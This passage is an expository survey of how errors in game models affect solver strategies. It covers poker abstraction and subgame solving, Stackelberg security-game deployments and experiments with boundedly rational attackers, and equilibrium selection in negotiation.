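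A program that merges situations, such as holding a king-high flush and holding a queen-high flush, has to play them all the same way. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus grouped the 2.4 billion possible hands on the last betting round into 1.25 million groups for the strategy it computed in advance. In poker, the moves left out are mostly bet sizes. A model might include only multiples of \$100 instead of every bet from \$100 to \$20,000.

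The opponent can still make a bet that the model leaves out, such as \$101. *Action translation* replaces that bet with one from the model. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) describes a rule from a 2007 competition program. If a bet $b$ falls between the modelled sizes $a$ and $c$, the program picks $a$ when $b/a$ is smaller than $c/b$, and $c$ when it is larger.

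Suppose the pot is 100 chips and the model includes only bets of 50 and 100. The program treats a bet of 70 as 50, which is closer by ratio (70/50 is 1.40, while 100/70 is 1.43). On the last round, calling 50 to win 150 is profitable if the chance of winning is above 25%, but calling 70 to win 170 requires 29%. A program with a 27% chance will therefore call the 70 and lose about 5 chips on average. If the bet comes on an earlier round, the program's figure for the pot also stays wrong for the rest of the hand.

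### Better models, worse strategies

Poker programmers assumed for years that a more detailed model would produce a stronger strategy. Waugh and colleagues tested this assumption in Leduc hold'em, a six-card toy game small enough for exact calculation. They solved various abstractions of the game and measured each strategy's exploitability in the full game, in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

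In one model, both players could tell only whether their private card was a king, and the resulting strategy had an exploitability of 272.2. When both players could also tell queens from jacks, exploitability rose to 359.9. Changing which bet sizes the model included gave equally erratic results. The full no-limit game in this experiment had twelve bet sizes.

| Player's bets in the model | Opponent's bets in the model | Exploitability in the full game |
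|---|---|---|
| All-in | All-in | 238.0 |
| Pot, all-in | Pot, all-in | 373.3 |
| Half pot, pot, double pot, all-in | The same four | 94.0 |
| All twelve | The same four | 103.2 |
| The same four | All twelve | 0.4 |
| All-in | All twelve | 5.7 |

In the last three rows, leaving out eight of the player's own bets caused almost no loss, but leaving out the same eight for the opponent caused a loss of 103.2.

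They use a smaller game to show why extra detail can hurt. The player chooses A or B, the opponent chooses a, b, c or d, and the table gives the player's payoffs.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If the model contains only B and c, the player has to choose B, which earns at least 5 in the full game. Adding A to the model makes the solver switch to A, because A earns 8 against c. But the real opponent can also play d, which the model omits, and A earns nothing against d.

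Adding one of the opponent's real options to the model can also lower the payoff that its equilibria guarantee in the full game. If the model contains A, B, a and b, its equilibria guarantee between 3.75 and 5.33, and 5.33 is the highest guarantee possible. Adding c leaves a single equilibrium, which guarantees only 3.27.

Waugh and colleagues proved that adding detail to the player's own side of the model cannot raise exploitability if the model gives the opponent every move and all the information she really has. The solver is then maximizing the player's true guaranteed value, and the added detail only gives it more strategies to choose from. But a model with all the opponent's options is usually too large to solve, and outside poker there may be no complete list of those options.

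An abstraction can also have several equilibria, so a strategy's exploitability depends partly on which one the solver happens to find. In one model, the player saw all her cards but the opponent could not tell queens from kings. The solver returned a strategy with an exploitability of 345.7, although the best equilibrium of the same model had 232.9. A player who ignored her own private card until the community card appeared, but whose model of the opponent was complete, had a lower exploitability than either, at 219.3.

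Some researchers treat this as overfitting, meaning that the strategy fits quirks of the model instead of the real game. In *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012) proposed *purification*, or always playing the most probable action in the computed strategy. They reasoned that small probabilities often come from the coarseness of the abstraction. Purification improved 19 of 24 Leduc poker strategies against an equilibrium opponent, and a program that used it won a division of the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition.

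Purification had a mixed effect on the worst case. In limit hold'em, it cut one program's exploitability in the full game from 464 to 350 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but raised another's from 235 to 437. It would be a poor choice for the defender with two sites, because she would always guard the first. Her worst average loss would rise from 3.33 to 5 if the model is right, and she would still lose 6 at the missing third site.

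### The local best response test

Nobody can compute an exact best response in full no-limit hold'em, so for a long time nobody knew how exploitable the leading programs were. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a way to calculate a lower bound on exploitability that takes little compute. Their *local best response* is a player with access to the tested program's strategy, meaning the probability of each action with each possible hand.

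1. At the start of a hand, it treats all the program's possible private hands as equally likely, apart from those that include its own cards.
2. After each action by the program, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the program would take that action with it. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.
3. On its own turn, it works out what each action would earn if nobody bet again after the program's reply.
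4. It takes the action that earns most, or folds if none earns more than zero.

Suppose the pot is 100 and the local best response has a 40% chance of winning if both players check to the end. Checking is worth 40. If it bets 100, the program would fold 60% of its hands, and against the rest the chance of winning is 20%. Betting is worth

$$0.6\times100+0.4\,(0.2\times200-0.8\times100)=44$$

so it bluffs. This player is greedy and looks only one action ahead, so it misses many better plans. But it plays legal poker, so a true best response would win at least as much on average.

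Lisý and Bowling tested four programs that merged cards, including the second- and third-placed entrants of the 2016 competition. All four lost more than 3 big blinds per hand, while a player who folds every hand loses 0.75. In every match between that year's top three, the winner gained less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Competitions had not exposed the weakness partly because few entrants looked for weaknesses in their opponents. Ganzfried and colleagues report that 15 of the 17 programs with published descriptions in 2010 played a fixed strategy.

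Most of the losses came from merging cards. The local best response won 4.7 big blinds per hand from the 2013 and 2014 versions of Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's program, using only bet sizes from the program's own model. Hyperborean never had to translate an unfamiliar bet, so missing bets could not have caused these losses.

A fifth program isolated the effect of missing moves because it merged no cards but its game model included only two bets, the size of the pot and all-in. Against an opponent limited to those bets, an exact best response would win only 0.09 big blinds per hand. With other bet sizes allowed, the local best response won 2.4. Choosing the translated bet partly at random reduced this to about 2.0. The strategy would therefore have looked nearly perfect when checked inside the game model, although in the real game it lost more than it would have by folding every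 hand.

### Solving again when an unlisted move appears

These results are for programs from 2013 to 2016. The next generation largely fixed the problem by handling unlisted moves as they came up.

In *nested subgame solving*, a program first computes a rough strategy, called a *blueprint*, for the whole game. When the opponent makes a bet that the blueprint lacks, the program builds and solves a new model of the rest of the hand that includes this exact bet. It repeats this each time the opponent makes another bet that was left out.

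The new solution has to fit the rest of the strategy. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a coin game. Player 1 sees a coin toss and can sell the coin, gaining \$0.50 if it landed heads and losing \$0.50 if tails. Or she can let player 2 guess how it landed, losing \$1 if he is right and winning \$1 if he is wrong. Player 2 should guess heads a quarter of the time. If the two payoffs for selling were swapped, he should guess heads three quarters of the time, even though player 1 can no longer sell when he guesses.

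The program therefore tries to limit how much the opponent can win with each possible hand, as DeepStack does, but estimates the limits from the blueprint. While solving, it lets the opponent either take the estimated amount for their hand or play on. Solvers that skip this step and assume the opponent has followed the blueprint often do well, but in one test this approach raised exploitability from 41 to 397 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

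Brown and Sandholm compared nested solving with translation in a reduced form of no-limit hold'em. The game allowed bets of half, three quarters and all of the pot, but one player's model lacked the three-quarter-pot bet. With translation, that player's exploitability in the game with all three bet sizes was 1.465 big blinds per hand. With nested solving, it was between 0.119 and 0.150, depending on the variant.

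The method works because a poor blueprint can still contain good estimates. In a related game, the second player wins about 37 thousandths of a big blind per hand under perfect play. Solving an abstraction 0.02% of the game's size gave an estimate of 35, even though an opponent could win 112 thousandths per hand against the first player's strategy from that abstraction.

DeepStack has no blueprint and solves afresh at each decision, so it does not need to translate the opponent's bets. When Moravčík and colleagues ran the local best response against it, DeepStack won by more than 0.35 big blinds per hand in every setting they tried. They note that this result does not prove DeepStack flawless. The local best response also lost to the program with only two bets when limited to that program's bets, although an exact best response would have won.

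Libratus used nested solving from the third betting round at the latest. Earlier in a hand, it still rounded unlisted bet sizes to nearby listed ones, and its four human opponents searched for sizes it handled badly. After each day's play, a program ranked the gaps they had found, and a supercomputer computed strategies for the top three overnight. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reported that "it was the pros themselves who taught Libratus about its weaknesses." Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds per hand over 20 days and 120,000 hands.

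Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) point out in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* that safe subgame solving guarantees only that the result is no worse than the blueprint. In their example, a player tries to match an opponent's hidden choice of heads or tails, but can also forfeit, which is always worse. If the blueprint forfeits half the time, a solver can return the same strategy and still meet the guarantee.

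One remedy is to solve the game as if the opponent plays on at least occasionally with every possible hand, so the strategy has to respond sensibly to all of them. In Leduc hold'em and two other small games, this never raised exploitability and sometimes more than halved it.

### When nobody can list the moves

All these repairs rely on the complete rules of poker, and so do the theoretical guarantees. Christian Kroer and Tuomas Sandholm have proved several bounds on how much a player can lose by solving an abstraction instead of the full game. To calculate them, an analyst matches each part of the full game to the part of the abstraction that represents it, then combines the differences in payoffs and in the probabilities of chance events. The analyst therefore needs to know the real payoffs and probabilities as well as the modelled ones.

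An analyst who knew about the missing site could treat an attack there as a version of an attack on the second site. The largest payoff error would then be 6, because the model would show no loss when the guard was at the second site. This would give a loose but correct bound of 12 on the defender's regret. But an analyst who knew enough to do this would simply add the site to the model.

Brown and Sandholm give a similar guarantee for nested solving. If the blueprint's estimates of what the opponent can earn are off by at most $\Delta$, exploitability is at most $2\Delta$ above the lowest level achievable by changing only the re-solved parts. In poker, $\Delta$ is probably small for a missing bet size, because a bet of three quarters of the pot is much like a bet of half the pot or the whole pot. But an unknown site, a new kind of weapon or a new contract clause may not resemble the known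 ones.

Programs can now learn a game model instead of having someone write it. In *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubíček and Lisý (2025) trained neural networks to predict the legal moves, the rewards and what each player would know next, and to group similar situations. The program then ran a version of CFR on the learned model. In three large versions of Goofspiel, a card game of hidden bids, it won 54% to 80% of its games against the self-play method behind DeepNash.

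Learning the model saves a programmer from writing out the rules for the search, but somebody still has to supply an accurate game. During training, a simulator provided complete games with the true legal moves and rewards. If a simulator lacks a move, whether it simulates a game or combat, the learned model will lack it too. The method also does not model chance events or reduce the number of moves. Even in a small game where the networks had room to represent every situation separately, the strategy remained somewhat exploitable, mainly because the predicted rewards were slightly wrong.

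Re-solving the game during play can work outside poker if the unexpected move is visible, there is still time to respond, and someone can estimate its consequences. A negotiator who receives an unforeseen proposal can often add it to the model before replying, although its payoffs will be guesses. The defender of the third site cannot do this because she learns of the move only after the attack is over.

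She could still copy Libratus's nightly repairs by adding the third site to the model after the first attack on it, which would cut her worst average loss from 6 to 4.29. This is reasonable for fare evasion or routine network intrusions, where each loss is small and the same situation recurs. Libratus could lose some hands without serious harm while its opponents exposed its gaps, and its designers knew that every gap would be a bet size. A defender facing a single serious attack has neither advantage.

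In the Leduc results, leaving out some of the opponent's options did far more damage than leaving out some of the player's own. One toy game cannot settle how far this applies elsewhere, but the reason is general. A planner's guarantee still holds when the model lacks some of her own options, but it can fail if the model lacks one of the attacker's. If she has a week to improve the model before any attack, she should probably spend it looking for other ways the attacker could strike rather than refining patrol schedules.

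## Security patrols and network defence: a wrong model of the attacker

A defender who knows what an attacker wants can do better than the guaranteed value. She can spend less time guarding the sites he doesn't care about and more time on the others. Her results then depend on whether she is right about what he wants and how well he pursues it. If she is wrong, she can lose more than the guaranteed value allows, which could not happen in the zero-sum version of the two-site game.

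Programs that work this way have scheduled real patrols since 2007. They treat the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds after observing it. Anyone who watches an airport for long enough can learn how often the police visit each terminal, so the model assumes that the attacker knows these probabilities but not where the police will be on a given day.

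*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes each target with four numbers, the defender's and the attacker's payoffs from an attack there with and without a guard. The paper notes that the games in deployed systems are not zero-sum, because an attacker may care about the cost of mounting an attack or its propaganda value, which may hardly matter to the defender.

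These solvers are related to the poker programs but are different software. Tuomas Sandholm, who later co-built Libratus, worked out with Vincent Conitzer in 2006 how to compute the best strategy to commit to. For each target, their method finds the schedule that serves the defender best among those that make that target the attacker's best choice. It then keeps the best of these schedules. Standard optimization software can do this without self-play or CFR. Neither Libratus's victory nor a bad patrol schedule is therefore evidence about the other kind of solver.

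### What the deployments showed

The first deployed system was ARMOR, which began scheduling police checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs at Los Angeles International Airport in 2007. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that ARMOR's developers based the payoffs on long interviews with airport security experts. They tied the payoffs to the number of lives an attack might take, using data on how many passengers were in each part of the airport at different times. IRIS followed in 2009 for the US Federal Air Marshal Service, which has too few marshals to cover every flight and must return each one to their starting point. PROTECT plans the US Coast Guard's port patrols and its escorts for ferries in New York, Boston and Houston.

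The evidence from ARMOR, IRIS and PROTECT is encouraging, but none of it tests whether the model of the attacker was right. Attacks on airports are so rare that nobody could count how many ARMOR prevented. The police seized many more guns and drugs after they began using it, and they kept it for ten years. But seizures at a single airport can rise for other reasons, and smugglers are not the attackers whose values the experts had estimated. The Transportation Security Administration evaluated IRIS independently and found it useful. Coast Guard data showed that PROTECT made patrols less predictable. The Coast Guard also reported more illicit activity in port with no extra patrols, presumably because crews noticed more of it.

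Fare evasion on the Los Angeles metro is common enough to allow a proper test of patrol schedules based on a game model. The first schedules failed because the model assumed that officers could follow them, but late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers. The researchers rebuilt the model to give officers a plan from wherever they were. In a 21-day comparison in 2013, officers using the new schedules caught significantly more evaders than those on the usual patrols.

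The other large source of data is poaching. PAWS predicts where poachers will set snares and plans patrols for rangers. At one point, only 60 rangers covered almost 4,000 square kilometres of Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda. The first PAWS model of poachers came from the airport work and was, by its developers' account, only partly successful on real data. There were few recorded snares for the size of the park, and rangers may have missed snares in places where they recorded none. Later versions used more machine learning. In an eight-month trial across 27 areas, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked where PAWS had predicted a high threat as where it had predicted a low one. This is good evidence for the predictions, but it doesn't show whether the game-theoretic part of PAWS improves on sending rangers to the places with the most predicted snares.

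The Stackelberg model assumes that the attacker watches the patrols before he strikes. If he doesn't, the error seems to be less serious than one might expect. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash equilibrium strategy for the game in which he doesn't watch, provided that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of the group. Patrols of airport terminals meet this condition. Air marshals' round trips do not, but in randomly generated games of that sort exceptions were extremely rare. Exceptions became common when the attacker could strike several targets at the same time.

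### An attacker who likes both sites equally

Suppose the attacker still values the two sites at 10 and 5, but the defender would lose 10 at the first and 1 at the second. If she guards the first site with probability $p$, he expects to gain $10(1-p)$ by attacking it and $5p$ by attacking the second. He prefers the first site when $p$ is below 2/3, and she then loses more than 3.33 on average; when $p$ is above 2/3 he prefers the second, and her average loss is $p$. She therefore wants the lowest $p$ that avoids making him prefer the first site. The solver returns $p=2/3$, with a predicted loss of 0.67.

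At exactly 2/3, however, the attacker gains 3.33 from either site, so the forecast is correct only if he chooses the second. Security solvers usually assume that he will, because they compute a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the follower plays a best response and breaks ties in the leader's favour. If he tosses a coin instead, the defender loses 2.0 on average, and if he always picks the first site, she loses 3.33, five times the forecast.

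The usual defence of this assumption is that the defender can break the tie herself. With $p=0.67$, the attacker gains 0.05 more from the second site, and the defender's loss is still 0.67 to two decimal places. Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir proved in 2010 that in almost all games a leader can in this way get as close as she likes to the forecast. On this view, the tie-breaking rule only makes the optimal solution well defined.

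This works against an attacker who notices a difference of 0.05 and whose values exactly match the model. If he values the first site at 10.5 instead, he would gain 3.47 by attacking it and 3.35 by attacking the second, so he attacks the first and the defender loses 3.30.

Guarding the first site with probability 0.75 is much safer. Against a rational attacker, the defender loses 0.75, only 0.08 more than the forecast. The attacker gains 3.75 from the second site and 2.50 from the first, so he would switch only if he valued the first site at more than 15. If he does attack the first site, she loses 2.50. She can also choose $p=10/11$, which doesn't require predicting him. She then loses 0.91 wherever he attacks, the lowest loss she can guarantee.

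### Why the best mix usually sits on a tie

This example is not a special case, because a theorem in *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, June 2026) covers almost all finite two-player games of this kind. The paper calls a commitment *unstable* if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. For any given follower payoffs, if the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one she has a single optimal commitment, and it is either pure, meaning that she always makes the same move, or mixed and unstable. If the follower's payoffs are random too, the pure commitments are stable.

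The two-site game shows how the proof works. The attacker's best target changes at $p = 2/3$. On either side of that value, the defender's loss is linear in $p$, so it is lowest at an end of the range. The ends are 0 and 1, which are pure strategies, and 2/3, where the attacker is indifferent between the sites. The tie at 2/3 would be harmless only if both attacks caused the defender exactly the same loss, which has probability zero when payoffs are drawn at random. Larger games have more dimensions, but the optimum still lies at a corner of a region in which the attacker's best target stays the same.

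Zero-sum games are the exception, because two targets that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. In the original two-site game, the defender lost 3.33 at $p=2/3$ whichever site the attacker chose.

Bulinski and colleagues also show that the harm is rarely negligible. If the leader's payoffs are spread evenly between $-W$ and $W$, the chance of a mixed optimum at which the wrong reply lowers her payoff by $\Delta$ or less is at most a constant times $\Delta/W$. The constant grows quickly with the number of strategies, so in large games the bound implies only that very small losses are unlikely.

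The theorem concerns payoff tables in which every entry can vary freely. It does not strictly cover security games with more than two targets, because their tables repeat the same few numbers, although the reasoning about ties is much the same. The theorem also does not contradict von Stengel and Zamir's result, which concerns the payoff a leader can get by moving slightly away from the optimal mix. That payoff is still good if the follower is perfectly rational, but the leader stays so close to the border that a small mistake by the follower does a lot of damage. In some games she cannot even move off the border in the right direction, because her guards have to follow fixed routes.

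### Attackers who make mistakes

How far should the defender move? One way to decide is to model the attacker's mistakes. Under *quantal response*, better options are more likely to be chosen but mistakes occur. In the usual version, if $U_j$ is what the attacker expects from target $j$, he attacks it with probability

$$q_j=\frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}}$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how rational the attacker is. At zero he picks a target at random, and as $\lambda$ grows he approaches a perfect best response. He is equally likely to attack two targets with the same $U$, however large $\lambda$ is. A defender who guards the first site with probability 2/3 therefore loses 2.0 to every such attacker, including an almost perfectly rational one.

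| Probability of guarding first site | Loss to a rational attacker | Loss when $\lambda=1$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (exactly 2/3) | 0.67, if the tie goes her way | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.14 | 2.50 |
| 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 1.40 |
| 0.91 (exactly 10/11) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The third row is the best strategy against an attacker with $\lambda=1$. A tiny shift to $p=0.68$ is not enough against him, since the defender still loses 1.81. In this small game, the guaranteed strategy in the last row does nearly as well against him as the third row, so it is the obvious choice for anyone unsure of $\lambda$. With more targets, a strategy that guards against every possible attack usually falls further short of the best one.

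Rahman, Sayed and colleagues studied the same problem in computer networks in *Beyond Best Response* (August 2026). Their defender places a decoy on one machine, choosing at random with probabilities the attacker knows, and the attacker picks a machine to break into. The payoffs come from the public severity scores of eight real vulnerabilities. They used four games, pairing networks of 8 and 16 machines with each of two versions of the scoring system.

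The strong Stackelberg forecast of the defender's payoff is provably too high by a definite amount even when the attacker is only very slightly imperfect. The forecast assumes that when several targets are equally attractive to the attacker, he picks the one that is best for the defender. A slightly imperfect attacker divides his attacks evenly among those targets, so the defender's actual payoff approaches the average over all of them.

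The size of this error varied widely. In the 16-machine game with the newer scores, five machines tied, and the defender got about −77.45 instead of the forecast −76.92. With the older scores, nine machines tied, and attacks on some of them hurt her far more than attacks on others, so she got about −80 instead of −63.09. Ties are more likely in real networks because they contain backup servers and other copies of the same machine. But the solver also creates ties between different machines, by spreading protection until several targets look equally attractive to the attacker.

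A defender who planned for quantal response did better than one who played the strong Stackelberg strategy, even when her assumed $\lambda$ was badly wrong. Rahman and colleagues tested six assumed values of $\lambda$ against six true values in all four games, and she did better in all 144 comparisons. In the 16-machine game with the newer scores, her advantage was between 0.03 and 0.49 points. Both strategies put decoys on the same five machines with nearly the same probabilities, so the gain came from small differences in those probabilities.

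All those attackers followed the quantal response formula, which favours a strategy designed for it. In the more useful test, one fixed strategy, with $\lambda=2$, faced 18 attackers, many of whom followed other rules. It won against 12, roughly tied with two and lost narrowly to four. The 12 included attackers whose errors followed a different distribution, and one who chose the nearly optimal target that was worst for the defender. The four losses, of 0.12 to 0.24 points, came against attackers who usually or always picked a single best target. One of these attackers wrongly assumed that the decoys were spread evenly.

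These games are not zero-sum, so the attacker's mistakes don't always help the defender. In one of the 8-machine games, she could get −48.94 against a perfectly rational attacker and −47.34 against a nearly random one, but only −51.19 against a moderately irrational one ($\lambda=0.5$).

Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 46% to 175% when they varied the payoffs in 25 ways. These figures deserve little weight because they are percentages of a score with an arbitrary zero point, and they are hard to reconcile with the main results, where the gain was under 1% in one 16-machine game and about 18% in the other. The attackers were all simulated, attacked once and never learned, and the values of $\lambda$ came from experiments on physical security. There is much stronger evidence that forecasts based on favourable ties are too optimistic than there is about how real hackers behave.

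### Pirates, doors and engineering students

Experiments with people began well before this. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, turned the Los Angeles airport problem into a game about treasure. Three pirates guarded eight doors, each door representing a terminal, and the subject tried to choose an unguarded one. Subjects could see the payoffs for each door. Each started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents per point. The 218 subjects, all engineering students, played 2,960 games.

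They compared DOBSS, the solver then in use at the airport, with a new one called COBRA. DOBSS assumes a perfectly rational attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour. COBRA changes two assumptions.

- The attacker may choose any target whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of his best, and the defender prepares for the choice that hurts her most. In the two-site game, $\varepsilon=2.5$ would lead her to guard the first site with probability 0.83.
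- The attacker's impression of the patrols is a blend. He gives weight $\alpha$ to the idea that every possible arrangement of guards is equally likely, and weight $1-\alpha$ to the true probabilities. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it should fade as he sees more.

Subjects either saw the guards' positions in 0, 5 or 20 earlier rounds or were told the exact probabilities. In the first of four sets of payoffs, when subjects knew the exact probabilities, DOBSS predicted an average payoff of +0.39 for the defender, but the actual average was −2.19. Only 12.5% of subjects chose the door DOBSS predicted or one at least as good for the defender. A version of COBRA predicted −0.30 and averaged −0.33, and 95% of subjects chose as predicted. DOBSS also did worse than a strategy that maximized the defender's guaranteed payoff.

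The researchers, however, designed three of the four sets of payoffs so that small departures from the attacker's best choice would hurt the defender, and the first set was the most severe. In the third set, with full information, DOBSS beat every other strategy by a statistically significant margin. Pita and colleagues later found a setting of $\alpha$ that scored −1.35 there against −1.50 for DOBSS, but they chose it after seeing the first results. The successful version in the previous paragraph also used $\alpha=0.37$, although the theory implies $\alpha=0$ for subjects who know the exact probabilities, so COBRA may have worked well for reasons other than the ones that motivated it.

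The fourth set of payoffs was zero-sum, so the attacker's mistakes could only help the defender. DOBSS and COBRA without anchoring therefore both produce the guaranteed-value strategy. Anchoring still helped when subjects had seen only five rounds.

### Limiting the damage or predicting the mistake

COBRA prepares for every target within $\varepsilon$ of the attacker's best and ignores the rest, so an attack just outside that cutoff can be disastrous. Quantal response has no cutoff, but it requires an estimate of $\lambda$. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) proposes a method called MATCH that avoids both problems. It limits the defender's extra loss from an attacker's mistake to $\beta$ times the attacker's own loss from that mistake. If the attacker gives up 2 points by choosing a worse target, the defender loses at most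 $2\beta$ points more than she expected.

In the two-site game, an attacker who wrongly chooses the first site gives up $5p-10(1-p)$, and the defender loses an extra $10(1-p)-p$. With $\beta=1$ the condition is

$$10-11p\le 15p-10\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\ge\tfrac{10}{13}\approx0.77$$

so MATCH would guard the first site slightly more often than the defender who chose 0.75. Mistakes that cost the attacker almost nothing can cost her almost nothing extra, which deals with ties directly. Nobody has to know how often he makes them.

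MATCH beat the leading quantal response method in tests on more than 100 sets of payoffs, even when researchers re-estimated the quantal response parameter $\lambda$ from plenty of data and left MATCH's parameter $\beta$ untuned. This raised the question of whether modelling attackers was useful at all.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, thought that the fault lay in the way quantal response measures what an attacker wants. It assumes that people multiply each payoff by its probability, as an economist would. Their alternative, *subjective utility quantal response* (SUQR), replaces $U_j$ with a simple weighted sum:

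$$w_1\times\text{chance of a guard}+w_2\times\text{reward}+w_3\times\text{penalty}$$

The SUQR weights estimated from 33 people playing ten games were −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. A rise of ten percentage points in the chance of a guard put people off about as much as losing 2.7 points of reward. In a separate test, SUQR's predictions were statistically consistent with people's choices in 51 of 100 sets of payoffs, compared with 8 for ordinary quantal response.

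When the defender guards the first of the two sites with probability 2/3, ordinary quantal response predicts that half of all attacks will be there. SUQR with these weights predicts 19%, because an attacker is twice as likely to meet a guard there as at the other site. If weights from an eight-door game apply to a game with two sites, this lower share of attacks would cut the defender's average loss from 2.0 to 1.18.

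Nguyen and colleagues then compared SUQR with MATCH on 22 sets of payoffs, chosen so that the two methods would give clearly different strategies. The whole study involved 547 people and 11,102 games. The table shows how many sets of payoffs each method did better on for the defender by a statistically significant margin.

| Attackers and game | SUQR better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
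| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| The same, against an improved MATCH | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Modelling the attacker clearly performs better in the first row, but the results in the second row are nearly even. The improved MATCH uses SUQR's weighted sum to measure the attacker's sacrifice and SUQR itself to choose $\beta$. Much of the original gap therefore came from knowing what people care about, and a method that only limits the damage can use this knowledge too.

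The experts were 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They were somewhat more rational than the online workers, with an estimated $\lambda$ of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but still far from perfectly rational. SUQR beat DOBSS on all 22 sets of payoffs, and by a significant margin on 19. This is probably the study's most important result, since a natural objection to the earlier experiments is that a serious attacker would calculate better than a student. SUQR's weights still came from the online workers, and its lead over MATCH was smaller than before.

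The last two rows show that data from the right game can improve a model. SUQR did less well when the number of targets rose from 8 to 24, but improved after the researchers re-estimated its weights from 388 choices in the larger game.

A force that deals with many similar offenders, such as fare evaders, can collect data like this and should probably model them. If it expects a single attack by a group it knows little about, it has no data for re-estimating the weights. MATCH then seems more sensible, although SUQR did no worse overall when its weights came from other people. Either method would improve on assuming that the attacker is perfectly rational and breaks ties in the defender's favour.

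These experiments tested one-off attacks, but people who attack repeatedly learn. In *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) found that existing models did not account for how attackers change their behaviour after a success or a failure. Collecting more data in the early rounds did not necessarily make a model reliable, because the attackers had met too few kinds of target and their choices showed little about what they would do elsewhere. The paper's own model, SHARP, assumes that attackers return to targets similar to those where they succeeded and avoid targets similar to those where they failed. A defender's old data are least useful when she changes her patrols, because the change creates new kinds of target.

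### When a wrong model helps

Knowing the follower better does not always help the leader. *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, November 2025) proves this for games in which a leader and a follower jointly steer a system over several steps, such as a delivery robot and a pedestrian trying not to collide. Each wants to limit its own effort and avoid ending up in the wrong place. The leader plans using a belief about the follower and replans partway through.

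In one example, the leader believed that the follower's cost of effort was about half its true value. Because the leader expected help, it did less in the opening steps, and the follower had to do more. The leader's total cost was 1,390.6, down from 1,493.9 with the correct belief. In a second example, a similar mistake made the leader almost idle throughout, and its cost fell from 347.2 to 299.4.

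A leader with correct beliefs would also have liked to stay idle, but could not commit to it. In the second example, it chose the best action at each step, given that it would do so at every later step too, and staying idle was never the best action at the time. The leader with the wrong belief stayed idle as if it had committed to doing so. A defender who commits once and keeps to her schedule cannot gain from a wrong belief in this way, because if she knows exactly how the attacker will respond, her solver already finds the best schedule.

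The gains from wrong beliefs were also a matter of luck. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each kind of follower in a collision-avoidance game. Wrong beliefs sometimes gave the lowest cost when the follower was chasing or avoiding the leader, but never when it was indifferent to the leader. On average, the correct belief came closest to the lowest cost, and the wrong ones were usually much worse. A leader that didn't know the follower's kind at the start but updated its belief from the follower's movements also did nearly as well as possible on average.

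## Negotiation: several parties, partly shared interests

A delivery robot and a pedestrian both want to avoid a collision, whereas a guard and an attacker have no such common interest. Most negotiations also involve some common interest. A buyer and a seller disagree about the price, but both would usually prefer some deal to none. When the parties can gain together, an equilibrium strategy may guarantee nothing, even if every number in the game model is right.

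### Two correct answers and no deal

Two companies are merging their customer records, and each must choose a data format before seeing the other's choice. They gain only if the formats match, and each prefers its own. The first company's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Second company picks A | Second company picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **First company picks A** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **First company picks B** | 0, 0 | 4, 6 |

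Both companies picking A is an equilibrium, and so is both picking B. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each company picks its own favourite with probability 0.6. The companies then choose different formats 52% of the time, and each earns 2.4 on average.

If each company runs its own solver, one may return the equilibrium at A and the other the equilibrium at B. Both companies then earn nothing, even though both answers are exact and the table is correct. Choosing different equilibria can't cause this kind of loss in a two-player zero-sum game.

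Playing safe doesn't help much either. The first company can guarantee itself 2.4 by picking A with probability 0.4, but it would get 4 by giving way. The safe strategy protects it from an opponent who wants to harm it, but the second company wants the formats to match.

Game theorists call the choice among several equilibria *equilibrium selection*. People usually make this choice by talking, or by following custom or precedent. The table contains none of these, so a solver must use an arbitrary rule. Even a sensible rule such as "pick the highest total" can't choose between the two agreements here, because both add up to 10.

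### Three or more players

With three players, the guarantee can fail even if nobody can gain from cooperating. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. In equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many ways to space them evenly.

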